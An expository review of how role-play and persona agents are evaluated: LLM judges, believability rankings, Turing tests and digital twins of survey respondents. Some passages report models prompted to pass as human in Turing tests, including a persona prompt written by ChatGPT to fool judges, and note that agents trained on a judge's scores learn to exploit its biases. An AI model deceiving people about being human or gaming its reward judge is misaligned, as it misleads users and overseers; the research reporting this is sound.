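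PRISM, the method that Li and colleagues propose, avoids nearly all ties by using the model's probabilities instead of asking it for a number. It covers three aspects of a reply: the speaker's aim, their attitude toward the other person, and their language style. For each aspect, the prompt offers three descriptions: one that fits the persona (A), one that is mixed or unclear (B), and one that doesn't fit (C). For the attitude of a highly agreeable persona, for example, A describes a warm and accommodating attitude and C a blunt one. The descriptions appear in random order so that a preference for the first option can't consistently favor the same description.

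The software reads off s, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each label, and computes

q(A) = e^s(A) ÷ (e^s(A) + e^s(B) + e^s(C))

This is the probability of A as a share of the three labels' total. The final score is the average over the three aspects:

score = (q_task(A) + q_stance(A) + q_style(A)) ÷ 3

For the reply in which Mrs Pell gives the widow another week, the judge model might rate her treatment of the customer by giving A a probability of 0.1, B 0.2 and C 0.6, with the remaining 0.1 going to other text. Then q(A) is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.11. If her aims get 0.20 and her style 0.90, the overall score is the mean of the three, 0.40. From the separate figures, the studio can see that she sounds right but behaves wrongly.

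With PRISM, Qwen2.5 put the right pairing first in 97.6% of easy groups and 68.2% of hard ones. The second figure is over 21 points higher than the best result that GPT-5.4, a newer and much stronger model, achieved with the rubric. PRISM has this lead mostly because it doesn't give equal scores. On pair-AUC, which counts ties as half, Qwen2.5 with PRISM scored 80.9% on the hard groups and GPT-5.4 scored 79.1%.

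With the same model, PRISM does more than break ties. Breaking Llama's ties at random on the easy groups would have raised its accuracy from 55.2% to about 70.9%, whereas PRISM raised it to 93.3%. Some of this gain may come from the descriptions in the prompt. On the Big Five tests, C describes the opposite of the target trait, which is the kind of wrong answer the easy groups contain. The studio would have to write such descriptions for Mrs Pell without knowing which mistakes her agents will make. It would also need a model with accessible token probabilities, in practice usually an open-weight one.

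### Matching people's preferences

*RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether judges prefer the same replies as people. Each item has a character profile, a conversation and two possible next replies. The better replies come from human-written dialogue. Because polished model prose is easy to tell from a novelist's, DeepSeek-V3.1 reworded the human lines to make the two styles similar. Three annotators with at least a master's degree in natural language processing compared the replies. A pair stayed in the test only if one reply was better in some respect and no worse in any other. A majority vote settled disagreements.

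In one batch of 1,000 pairs, 713 passed an automatic filter and only 172 of those passed the human one. After the rewording, annotators disagreed on only 2.8% of pairs, down from 14.2%. Since people find most of the answers clear, a good judge should do well on this test, where guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Type | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| RoleRM | Reward model trained for role-play | 88.3% |
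| InternLM2-20B-Reward | General reward model | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 69.1% |
| GPT-5 | Prompted judge | 67.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted judge | 65.2% |
| CharacterRM | CharacterEval's reward model | 61.1% |

Ding and colleagues tested the prompted judges with both a pairwise prompt, with the order swapped, and a rating from 0 to 9, and reported whichever did better. The published percentages correspond to 431 pairs in total, so each average has a margin of error of about four points. The results show that GPT-4o and GPT-5 are both far from matching people, but they do not establish that GPT-4o is the better judge.

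Average agreement can hide large differences between kinds of judgement. GPT-5 agreed with people on 82% of the pairs about following instructions and 60% of those about safety, while GPT-4o agreed on 71% and 79%. A studio that mainly cares whether Mrs Pell stays suitable for children would want to look at the safety figures, although each category has only 50 to 71 pairs.

RoleRM, which Ding and colleagues built themselves, is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it on people's rankings of role-play replies, along with more general preference data. Its 88.3% suggests that the annotators' preferences were consistent enough for a model to learn, so the other judges' low scores are not just noise in the labels. (The improvement of "over 24%" in the paper's abstract is relative. The gap to the next best model is 17.7 points.)

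RoleRM may not do as well on other tests. Its training rankings followed the same seven headings as this test and drew on many of the same collections of dialogue, though not the same items. It could have learned the preferences of one group of annotators, or learned to detect how the pairs were made, since the better replies began as human writing and many of the worse ones came from a model. Rewording reduces such clues but may not remove them all. CharacterRM did worse on this test than several general-purpose models, which shows that a specialized judge can do badly outside the setting it was built for.

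### What the judge has to compare with

A judge's training data may cover Harry Potter, but it will contain little about a minor social-media personality. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *From Memory to Behavior*, where they built agents that play real influencers and answer their followers' comments. They gave the judge three kinds of reference material: facts about the influencer, speaking habits, and reactions. A reaction links a situation to a state of mind and a way of behaving. For example, an insult might make the influencer angry and lead to a sharp answer.

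A popular influencer's replies produce too many of these notes to fit in one prompt, so a program groups similar notes and keeps a typical one from each group. If there are M notes of one kind, it keeps √(M/2), so 200 notes are reduced to 10. The notes come from the test data rather than the history the agents use. With these notes as references, the judge's scores correlated moderately with human judgements.

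The choice of reference determines which differences a judge can detect. Peng and colleagues compared five agent designs built on DeepSeek-V3.2 and averaged the scores over five influencers. All five designs scored between 91.4 and 92.2 on factual memory, because a reply to a comment rarely needs any facts. Their scores ranged from 42.0 to 61.1 on speaking style and from 68.5 to 75.8 on reactions. A judge given only a factual biography would have found almost no difference between the designs.

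The judge's reference notes may also have helped the winner. Peng and colleagues' own design, which scored best on style and reactions, organizes its persona under the same three headings as the notes, and the same method extracts both. If a rival captured an influencer's sense of humour in some other way, the judge might give it less credit than a human follower would.

Zhang and colleagues, who built DualMem, instead gave their judge a model answer to each question as a reference. This makes scoring easier, since the judge can check whether a reply contains the same facts and interprets them the same way. The method suits questions with a fairly definite answer, such as why a neighbour has stopped coming to choir. It would be less useful for scoring Mrs Pell's replies, because she could refuse a widow in many good ways.

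### How good agreement and poor judgement can both be true

The DualMem study reports some of the best agreement between a judge and people. Two people and GPT-5.1 scored replies to 200 questions. GPT-5.1's scores correlated at 0.82 with one person's and 0.84 with the other's, while the two people's scores correlated at 0.88. By this measure, replacing one of the people with GPT-5.1 would have made little difference. However, the people had the same material as the judge, including the reference answer. Some of the agreement may therefore come from comparing replies with the same text, and the judge and the people might agree less about whether a reply sounds like the character.

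The study also reports agreement of over 99% between GPT-5.1 and a second judge, Gemini 3 Pro. This figure is much weaker evidence than it sounds. For each of four measures, such as character consistency, it compares the two judges' average scores:

agreement = 1 − average of (|GPT-5.1's score − Gemini's score| ÷ GPT-5.1's score)

Because the agreement score uses averages over all the replies, it can't detect disagreement about individual ones. If one judge gives two replies a 3 and a 5, and the other gives them a 5 and a 3, both average 4 and the agreement is 100%.

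The formula also gives high values for systems that clearly differ. Using GPT-5.1's scores, it gives about 95% for two rival memory systems, O-Mem and DualMem, and 89% for DualMem and an agent with no long-term memory. Zhang and colleagues treat the differences between these systems as real improvements, so 95% on this scale can't mean "practically the same". The figure does show that the second judge was about as generous as the first, and the published scores show that both judges ranked the three systems rated by the second in the same order.

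The correlations are better evidence, but they measure something different from the tests with hard negatives. A correlation is high when a judge separates good replies from bad ones across the whole range. Suppose a panel's average ratings for six replies are 1.0, 1.2, 3.0, 3.2, 5.0 and 5.2, and a judge gives them 1, 1, 3, 3, 5 and 5. The correlation is 0.998, even though the judge gave the same score to both replies in every close pair. GPT-5.4 did something similar in Li and colleagues' tests, where it was nearly perfect with opposite personalities but often gave equal scores to similar ones.

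The studies also chose their material differently. *PersonaEval* removed the items that Qwen-max found easy, and Li and colleagues deliberately built near misses. The DualMem study used a random sample of 200 questions and gave the judge a model answer for each. A judge could easily do well on the DualMem questions and badly on the other two sets, so a validation figure is a good guide only to comparisons of the same kind. A high correlation on a mixed sample is reassuring if the studio wants to weed out agents that don't keep to their assigned identity, but to choose between two good versions of Mrs Pell, it needs people's verdicts on pairs of good replies.

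### Choosing between two good agents

An imperfect judge makes a real difference look smaller. Suppose players would prefer the new Mrs Pell to the old one in 60% of conversations, and the judge agrees with players 69% of the time, about GPT-4o's rate in Ding and colleagues' test. If its mistakes are random, it will prefer the new version in

0.60 × 0.69 + 0.40 × 0.31 = 0.538

or about 54% of conversations. To distinguish 60% from an even split with a 95% margin of error, the studio would need about 90 human verdicts. To distinguish 53.8%, it would need about 660 from the judge. That is still cheap, which is a good argument for using a judge even when it is often wrong.

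The argument fails if the mistakes aren't random. If the judge tends to pick longer replies and the new Mrs Pell talks more, extra conversations will only make the studio more certain of the wrong answer. With 100 human verdicts on pairs from the two versions, the studio could check for this by counting how often the judge wrongly picks each version. A much higher count for one version would suggest that the judge is biased towards it.

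### When the judge also trains the agent

Random mistakes can become systematic when developers train an agent on a judge's scores, because the agent learns whatever earns a high score, including any habit that the judge overrates. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games*, Zhong, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained models to play characters in a game where one player is secretly the murderer. A character's introduction has no single correct answer, so a strong language model scored each one, and its score was the whole reward.

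For the discussion that follows, Zhong and colleagues added a rule that doesn't depend on the judge's taste:

reward = γ × judge's score + (1 − γ) × choice score

The choice score is 1 if the character questions the murder suspect, 0.5 if she questions someone else and 0 if she questions herself. The weight γ sets how much the judge's score counts. The rule limits what an agent can gain by pleasing the judge, though it would also penalize a player with a good reason to question someone else first.

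The results for older models show why a role-play score should be paired with a measure of task success, since the role-play scores did not indicate which model was better at solving the crime. Among three commercial models, Claude had the highest score for coherent and natural role-play, 7.89 out of 10, but named the murderer in only 19.2% of games. GPT-4V had the lowest score, 6.43, and named the murderer in 24.2%.

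A developer who trains with one judge should test with another, and with people. Zhang and colleagues did this for DualMem's replies but were less careful in a separate test of its stored insights. They describe the judge in that test as independent. It was given neither the reference insights nor the name of the system that wrote each insight it judged, but it was GPT-5.1, the model that had supplied the training rewards.

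## Asking people whether the agent seems human

Evaluators check model judges against people's ratings, so it matters what those ratings measure. Two procedures are commonly used to ask people whether an agent seems human. In a believability ranking, raters compare responses from several versions of an agent and rank the versions by how convincing they are. First place means only that a version was more convincing than the others on the list. In a three-party Turing test, a judge chats with a person and an agent at the same time and decides which one is the person. If judges pick the agent half the time, they cannot tell the two apart. Both procedures record people's impressions, and even the Turing test doesn't measure how closely the agent's messages resemble the real person's.

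### Ranking the residents of an artificial town

*Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023) set the pattern for ranking studies. Its 25 agents lived for two simulated days in a game town called Smallville. Each agent's memory held observations, plans, and reflections, which are conclusions the agent draws from its experiences. An agent called Maria had talked with Wolfgang many times, but without reflections she didn't know what he liked and couldn't think of a birthday present for him, whereas with them she suggested books on composing music mathematically.

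After the two days, the researchers asked each agent 25 questions, five each on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections. (One reaction question was "Your breakfast is burning! What would you do?") They put the same questions to versions of each agent with parts of the memory switched off. All the versions shared the history that the full agent had built up. For a human comparison, one crowdworker per agent watched a replay of the agent's two days, looked through its memory and answered in its voice.

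One hundred raters each watched the replay of one agent's life and ranked the five sets of answers. TrueSkill, a system for rating players of online games, converted the ranks into ratings:

| Who answered | Rating |
|---|---|
| Agent with full memory | 29.89 |
| Agent without reflections | 26.88 |
| Agent without reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworker playing the agent | 22.95 |
| Agent without any memory | 21.21 |

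With TrueSkill's default settings, the three-point gap between the top two rows means the full agent would beat the version in the second row in about 69% of head-to-head comparisons. It would beat the crowdworkers in about 88%. Ratings fell each time the researchers removed another part, which is good evidence that the memory made the answers more convincing. But the removals were cumulative, so the researchers didn't test an agent with reflections but no plans.

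Park and colleagues also describe the gap between the top and bottom agents as eight standard deviations. The gap may be smaller than it sounds, because the standard deviation here is TrueSkill's uncertainty about each rating, which shrinks as more people vote, not the spread in believability from one answer to the next.

### Why beating the crowdworkers proves little

The oddest result in the table is that answers written by human crowdworkers did not rank significantly higher than those of an agent that could not remember its own acquaintances. This could hardly have happened if the raters had been judging how human the answers were. They were probably favoring answers that fitted the agent's recorded life, and software that searches the whole record has an advantage over a worker who has just watched a replay.

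The workers were also playing strangers. One of the researchers checked one answer from each of them for coherent sentences and the right voice, and had to replace four of the 25 sets. Park and colleagues wanted a basic level of competence to compare with, and they say it was not the best that people could do. A skilled actor with a day to prepare might have beaten every agent. Even if the agents had beaten the actor, that would only show that they were good at playing Smallville residents. To find out whether the agents behave like people, the researchers would have needed real people's accounts of their own days, or records of what those people did.

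The researchers noticed behaviour in the town that an interview might not reveal. Mei greeted her husband formally and ended their chats with "It was good talking to you as always." Isabella, who was planning a Valentine's Day party, accepted almost every suggestion from her neighbours, including a Shakespeare reading, and eventually said she was very interested in literature. Some agents walked into a one-person bathroom that was already occupied.

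The results for the whole town lack a human comparison too. News of Isabella's party spread from one agent to 13, and the researchers confirmed from the memory records that all of them had actually heard about it. Five of the 12 guests came. Of the seven who stayed away, four had said they were interested but never planned to go. This seems lifelike, but that is only an impression without figures for comparable human guests.

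### Picking the person out of two

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports the best-known three-party test of language models. An extended version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, appeared in May 2026. Judges had up to five minutes to exchange messages with a person and a machine on a split screen. The 284 participants were undergraduates in San Diego or workers from Prolific, a recruitment site, and they took turns as judge and human witness. They played 1,023 games, typically with eight messages each.

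Some of the models received a persona prompt and some did not. The researchers also included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the judges were paying attention. If judges couldn't spot ELIZA, their failure to spot a newer system would mean very little. The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human:

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers |
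|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if judges pick it as the human at a rate not significantly below 50%. This criterion is easier to meet in a small sample. Prolific workers picked GPT-4.5 without a persona in 32 of 76 games (42%), which was not significantly below chance. If they had picked it at the same rate over 254 games, the number it played with a persona, it would have clearly failed.

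Over both groups, judges picked GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human 73% of the time, so they usually took the real person for the machine. If GPT-4.5 had written exactly as people do, judges would have picked it half the time, so they were responding to a real difference and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen therefore argue that the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a person, or how badly it fits the judge's idea of a machine. Some judges chose ELIZA because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude.

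### What the persona prompt changed

The prompt without a persona already included an instruction to convince the judge that the model was human, along with the rules of the game and recent news. The persona prompt added an instruction to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. This raised GPT-4.5's overall rate from 36% to 73% and Llama's from 38% to 56%. The base models were the same, so the gain came from the agent design. "GPT-4.5 passes the Turing test" is therefore an incomplete description of the result, especially since the researchers picked this persona after trying five prompts on seven models.

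Jones and Bergen don't think the prompt undermines the pass. They argue that every machine needs some instructions and that a developer could train the same behaviour into the model. This is a fair defence, but it also means that a low score may reflect a bad prompt rather than a limit of the model. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggested that the models could appear human but were less able to work out how to do so.

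A newer model managed this second part. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, told ChatGPT 5.2 about their planned Turing test in Finland and asked it to suggest a prompt for the machine. The suggested prompt described a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, leaves sentences unfinished and sometimes forgets details. It also warned against lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly validation. The researchers used this prompt and added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three.

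None of these tests measures persona fidelity, because the judges never see the persona. GPT-4.5 might have passed just as easily if it had dropped its introverted persona and written like a chatty forty-year-old. The results are also weak evidence about other roles. Slang and short replies may match a judge's idea of a stranger online, but an agent playing Walter, the retired bus driver with the bad hip, would have to convince people in some other way.

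### Longer games, Finnish and speech

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated their test with 205 new Prolific workers and 15-minute games. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, Llama in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. Llama is the only language model in both versions, and its rate among Prolific workers fell from 65% to 56%. The drop could be chance, or the extra time may have helped judges a little.

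The Finnish games, played in May 2026, lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but in that time the judge typically asked only five questions and also answered someone else's. Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that the machine would fail because everyday Finnish differs so much from the written language. The judges did no better than chance, but 36 games are too few to rule out that judges are right about two thirds of the time.

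Speech is harder for machines than text, or was until recently. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged individual voice dialogues. Every voice system passed as human in fewer than 40% of cases, while real speakers did so in 87% in English and 70% in Chinese. When listeners judge one voice at a time, a machine has to match the rate for real speakers, and 50% has no special meaning.

### Differences that judges miss

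When judges fail to identify the machine, either its text is no different from a person's or the judges have missed the difference. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell these two cases apart. They collected answers from people and from GPT models to questions about short stories involving lies, irony and misunderstandings. They kept only correct answers, then showed each of 3,824 people one human answer and one model answer. They also trained a simple statistical classifier on 12 features of the text, such as length, typos and punctuation.

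The classifier separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98.3% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5%. People did worse, especially with GPT-5. On a sensitivity scale where 0 is guessing, their score for finding the AI answer fell from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with GPT-5, and their score for finding the human answer fell from 1.10 to 0.27. Many people still relied on length, which had helped identify GPT-4's answers but was no longer useful with GPT-5's. GPT-5 itself was much better than people at telling the answers apart. The models had no instructions to pass as human, so a good persona prompt might have made their answers harder to classify.

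The Finnish judges made a similar mistake. In 23 of their 178 interim judgements, they cited colloquial language as a sign of a human. They were right in two of these, wrong in 15 and undecided in six. The machine's prompt included an instruction to use everyday expressions, so the judges were relying on a feature that the machine was imitating. Judges did better when they looked for memories, tastes and other signs of a personal life.

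### When the impression is the product

None of this is a serious objection to believability for the game studio. Players who visit Mrs Pell's pawnshop want to feel that they are haggling with a hard old woman in 1845. Nobody will check her against the records of real pawnbrokers, so she only needs to convince the players, and a ranking by players measures this directly. The studio could also use the 2023 study's method of removing one part at a time to find out whether an expensive memory system makes her more convincing.

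A Turing test suits the studio less well, because players already know that Mrs Pell is software. Jones told UC San Diego that the test "is a game about lying for the models", but Mrs Pell needs to be a good character, which doesn't require anyone to believe she is human.

Companion apps also depend on the impression their agents make, but a higher score isn't always better for them. Park and colleagues warned that users might become too attached to agents or rely on them too much, even when they know the agents are software. They recommended that agents disclose that they are software and avoid inappropriate behaviour such as returning a declaration of love. A developer who follows this advice would accept a lower Turing-test score, and should measure attachment and reliance separately from believability.

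### When the agent replaces a research subject

Researchers who use agents as simulated participants want to learn about people, and an observer's impression of an agent is a poor substitute for data about people. Many have relied on such impressions anyway. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg found that 15 of 35 papers on simulated societies used only subjective validation, and 22 used it as their only primary method. Some researchers used ratings by crowdworkers, some watched their simulation and argued that it resembled a known social pattern, and others asked a language model for its opinion. The review's search ended in March 2025, but *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) still describes validation as an open problem.

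Larooij and Törnberg object that raters often look at something irrelevant to the research question. Suppose a team builds a simulated social network to test a new way of ranking posts, and raters say the posts read like real ones. But the effect of the ranking depends on which posts users react to and when, which nobody has checked. Larooij and Törnberg also found that quantitative comparisons of simulated and real text often showed clear differences. The models' text was longer, more polite and more articulate.

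A simulation can even produce the right overall pattern for the wrong reasons. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) takes an example from the philosopher Carl Craver. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers correctly, but most people don't multiply that way. Such a simulation may predict well where someone has checked it against real outcomes, but that gives little reason to trust its answer about an untried policy.

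The Turing-test results make it doubtful that an agent must seem human to be a good stand-in for a person. A researcher who kept only the witnesses that judges took for human would have discarded the real person in 73% of the games against GPT-4.5 with a persona. Real people can be dull, evasive or strangely formal, and a study of people needs to include them. Park and colleagues wrote that their agents should "never be a substitute for real human input" in studies, and proposed using them for early prototypes. Comparing agents with known experimental effects is a more relevant test for research.

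### Running a study of believability

The studio should recruit judges who resemble its players, since judges' backgrounds matter in Turing tests. The San Diego undergraduates were better than Prolific workers at spotting machines, possibly because they could ask a fellow student about campus life. Experience with chatbots is a less certain advantage. It made no consistent difference in Jones and Bergen's games, and in *Beyond pass or fail* frequent users were better at finding GPT-5's answer but not at finding the human one. Recording this experience is safer than assuming it helps.

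Length had little measurable effect within the range researchers have tried. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), in which participants tried to recognize real online discussions, found no significant effect of length, and neither did the speech study. But players may come back to Mrs Pell for weeks, and the simulated student with ADHD lost most of his symptoms within 14 replies. Raters should therefore read conversations from late in the game as well as from the first visit. They should also see more than one answer to each question, because a single answer may be good by luck. *Lyfe Agents* (2023) put each interview question to its agents three times for this reason.

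The choice of human comparison deserves more effort than it usually gets. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built an agent to imitate one member of their team and compared it with that person's friends, who attempted the same imitation. The friends knew their subject well, which makes them stronger opponents than crowdworkers who had just watched a replay. Judges preferred the agent to the friend in seven of ten rounds. The 95% interval runs from about 40% to 89%, so the result can't be distinguished from chance, as Wellyanto and colleagues say. Earlier studies were sometimes just as small and less careful. *User Behavior Simulation with Large Language Model based Agents* (2023) based its conclusions about two memory functions on 20 pairs of samples for each. Even a 14-to-6 split in a sample that size would be compatible with no preference.

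An average can also hide disagreement. If half the players rank Mrs Pell first of five characters and the other half rank her last, her average rank is third, just as it would be if everyone ranked her third. The studio would probably want to keep her in the first case and rewrite her in the second, so it needs to see how many players gave her each rank. A live Turing test has only one judge per conversation, so researchers can't tell whether another judge would have agreed. If several people read the same transcript afterwards, researchers can calculate kappa, but these readers can't ask questions of their own. A studio with enough players could use both methods, and it should count "can't tell" as a separate answer, as the Finnish researchers did with their least confident verdicts.

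## Checking an agent against the person it imitates

A digital twin could pass every test of believability and still give answers that the person it imitates would not give. Researchers can check for this by asking that person the same questions.

### How the check works

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) used a procedure that later studies share. Early in 2025 they surveyed 2,058 Americans in four waves, which together took the average participant nearly two and a half hours. The first three waves covered demographics, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences, along with a pricing survey and 16 classic experiments on biases in judgement. The researchers held back the 88 questions in the pricing survey and the experiments, and put each person's other answers into a prompt. GPT-4.1 mini then answered the held-back questions as that person, and a program compared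 its answers with the real ones.

In the fourth wave, the same people answered the 88 questions again and matched their own earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy. The twins' accuracy was 71.7%. Dividing the twins' accuracy by the people's gives a retest-normalised accuracy of about 88%, the adjusted figure mentioned earlier.

That sounds close to perfect, but random guessing scored 59.2%, which the same division turns into 72%. If guessing counts as 0 and the people's own consistency as 1, the twins score

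(71.7 − 59.2) ÷ (81.7 − 59.2) = 0.56

Random guessing is also an easy baseline to beat. Running the same model with no persona shows how much it can predict from general knowledge of people. Running it with only age, sex, party and similar facts shows whether hundreds of further answers add anything. A tougher baseline predicts the most common or average answer to each question for everyone, which requires some human data but no knowledge of the individual. Toubia and colleagues reported only the random-guessing baseline.

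### Two hours of interview

The best results so far come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). In the summer of 2024, an AI voice interviewer asked 1,052 US adults about their life stories and their views on society, for about two hours each. The participants then completed the General Social Survey (GSS), a personality questionnaire, five economic games with real money and five experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

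The first version of the paper reported that interview-based agents matched people's GSS answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own when retested. The current version, revised in late 2026, uses Claude Opus 5.5 and tests more kinds of persona. The last column below shows each accuracy divided by the retest figure.

| Basis for the answers | GSS accuracy | Share of retest |
|---|---|---|
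| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| A paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Demographics predicted people's answers barely better than assuming everyone gave the most common answer. The interview closed half the gap between that baseline and the consistency of people's own answers, and the interview and survey together closed two thirds. This is good evidence that the twins use information about the individual.

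A twin could also score well because the interviewer had already asked a survey question. Park and colleagues therefore screened all 54,694 pairings of interview and survey questions and removed 27 survey questions that overlapped. Some answers remained in the transcripts because people mention many things in two hours. Participants stated the answer to about one scored question in ten and gave grounds for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

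The twins did much worse on the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, their choices differed from the real people's by an average of 0.29 when the model had the interview and survey, and by 0.27 when it had only demographics. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. People differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21, so their choices were partly predictable, but the two-hour interview about their lives did not help the model predict them.

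### The Columbia mega-study

Toubia and several of the same colleagues then gave the Twin-2K-500 twins a harder test, in the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues that supplied the earlier examples of accuracy and correlation. In total, 1,784 of the original participants returned for at least one study and answered new questions on subjects such as hiring algorithms, online privacy, luxury goods and the sharing of misinformation. GPT-4.1 (April 2025 version) played the twins. The team registered all 164 outcomes in advance.

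Each full persona contained a person's answers to more than 500 questions. The rescaled column sets guessing at 0 and a perfect match at 1, so the full persona scores (0.748 − 0.629) ÷ (1 − 0.629), or 0.32.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Rescaled | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full persona | 0.748 | 0.32 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic answers | 0.746 | 0.32 | 0.145 |
| No persona | 0.734 | 0.28 | 0.080 |
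| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 | 0.001 |

The difference in accuracy between the full persona and demographics alone was not statistically significant. The model without any persona achieved 88% of the full twin's gain over guessing (0.105 ÷ 0.119). A perfect score is not achievable because people change their answers, and the mega-study asked each question only once. A lower ceiling would raise all the rescaled scores in the same proportion, so the 88% would not change.

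The correlations show a clearer benefit from the full persona, but they are low. If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.197 means that the twins put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time. Demographics alone would manage 55%, no persona 53% and a coin 50%. (The model without a persona does better than the coin because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the model reacted to the wording.)

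Peng and colleagues also examined the twins' errors. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers of the model without a persona than to those of the real people, and closest to those of the demographics-only version. The twins were more accurate for people with more education and income, and for people with moderate politics. They also expressed more trust than their human counterparts and more acceptance of hiring algorithms. On questions with a right answer, they tended to give it when the person did not.

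The choice of model does not explain the poor results. The team tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, and the best correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with the randomness turned off. A summary about a tenth as long as the full persona worked about as well as the full version. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) later ran the original Twin-2K-500 questions on several other models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, so none was clearly better than GPT-4.1 mini had been in 2025.

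### Correlating across questions or across people

Peng and colleagues point out that the interview study reported much higher correlations than their mega-study, but the two teams calculated them differently. Park and colleagues correlated across questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues correlated across people for each question.

Suppose Ruth and Dev rate three statements from 1 to 7, and a lazy model gives both of their twins the average answers:

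| Statement | Ruth | Dev | Either twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children should learn to read | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| I enjoy standing in queues | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| I like jazz | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Across the three questions, the correlation is 0.93 for Ruth and her twin and 0.87 for Dev and his. These correlations are high because nearly everyone prefers literacy to queues. But the two twins give the same answer as each other on every question, so they can't show that Ruth likes jazz more than Dev does. When twins all give the same answer to a question, the mega-study counts the correlation across people as 0.

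Digital twins of real people show the same pattern. In Zhang and Ma's tests on the Twin-2K-500 questions, correlations across questions were medium to large. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and in about half of the tasks they were no better than those from random answers.

A persona can also improve the ordering of people without bringing the twins' answers any closer to the people's own. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. With demographics alone, both twins might answer 3. With full personas, they might answer 3 and 5, which ranks the two people correctly but still misses each rating by one point. On the actual question used for this example, the full persona raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

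The right measure depends on the use. A company that wants to know which customers will buy a product needs the correlation across people. A high correlation across questions would be relevant to choosing between products for one customer, but only if it were higher than the correlation for the average person's answers.

### How much of the score is the average answer

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested the lazy model on real data, using a baseline that predicts a person's answer to each question as the average of the other participants' answers. They compared this baseline with twins built by earlier researchers. Accuracy is out of 100, and the calculation differs slightly between rows.

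| Data | Model | Twins | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-study | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1 mini | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| US election survey, 2016 | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| 40 social science experiments | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 |

Predicting the average answer beat the digital twins every time. On Twin-2K-500 it reached 92.6% of retest accuracy, compared with 89.0% for the twins, so a high retest-normalised accuracy does not require any knowledge of the individual. The same twins could look good in Toubia and colleagues' 2025 study and poor in the mega-study because the 2025 study used a score that rewards staying near the average, while the mega-study used the correlation across people, which does not.

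The comparison is a little unfair in practice, because the baseline needs other people's answers to the same question, and a company with a new question doesn't have them. A model that can estimate the average answer without a survey may be useful, even though it wouldn't be simulating anyone in particular.

To measure how well the twins' answers reflect individuals, Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average human answer from both the person's answer and the twin's. If the average liking for jazz is 4, Ruth's 6 becomes +2. They then squared the correlation between the people's remainders and the twins' to get the share of the differences between people that the twins account for. That share was 5.3% on Twin-2K-500 and 4.4% in the mega-study.

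In the Twin-2K-500 retest, about 61% of the variation around the average persisted when people answered again, so erratic answering doesn't explain low figures like these. The twins' 5.3% is less than a tenth of that 61%. Nearly all of the stable variation is specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do and likes queues less. Very little comes from habits such as giving high answers to everything. Participants' earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of this question-specific part, and the twins recovered about 10%.

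The twins do capture a little information about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues paired each mega-study participant with someone else's twin, the 4.4% fell to almost zero. The personas also contain more information than the language model uses. An ordinary statistical model, trained on other participants' answers to the target question, accounted for 9.0% of the differences in the mega-study and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500.

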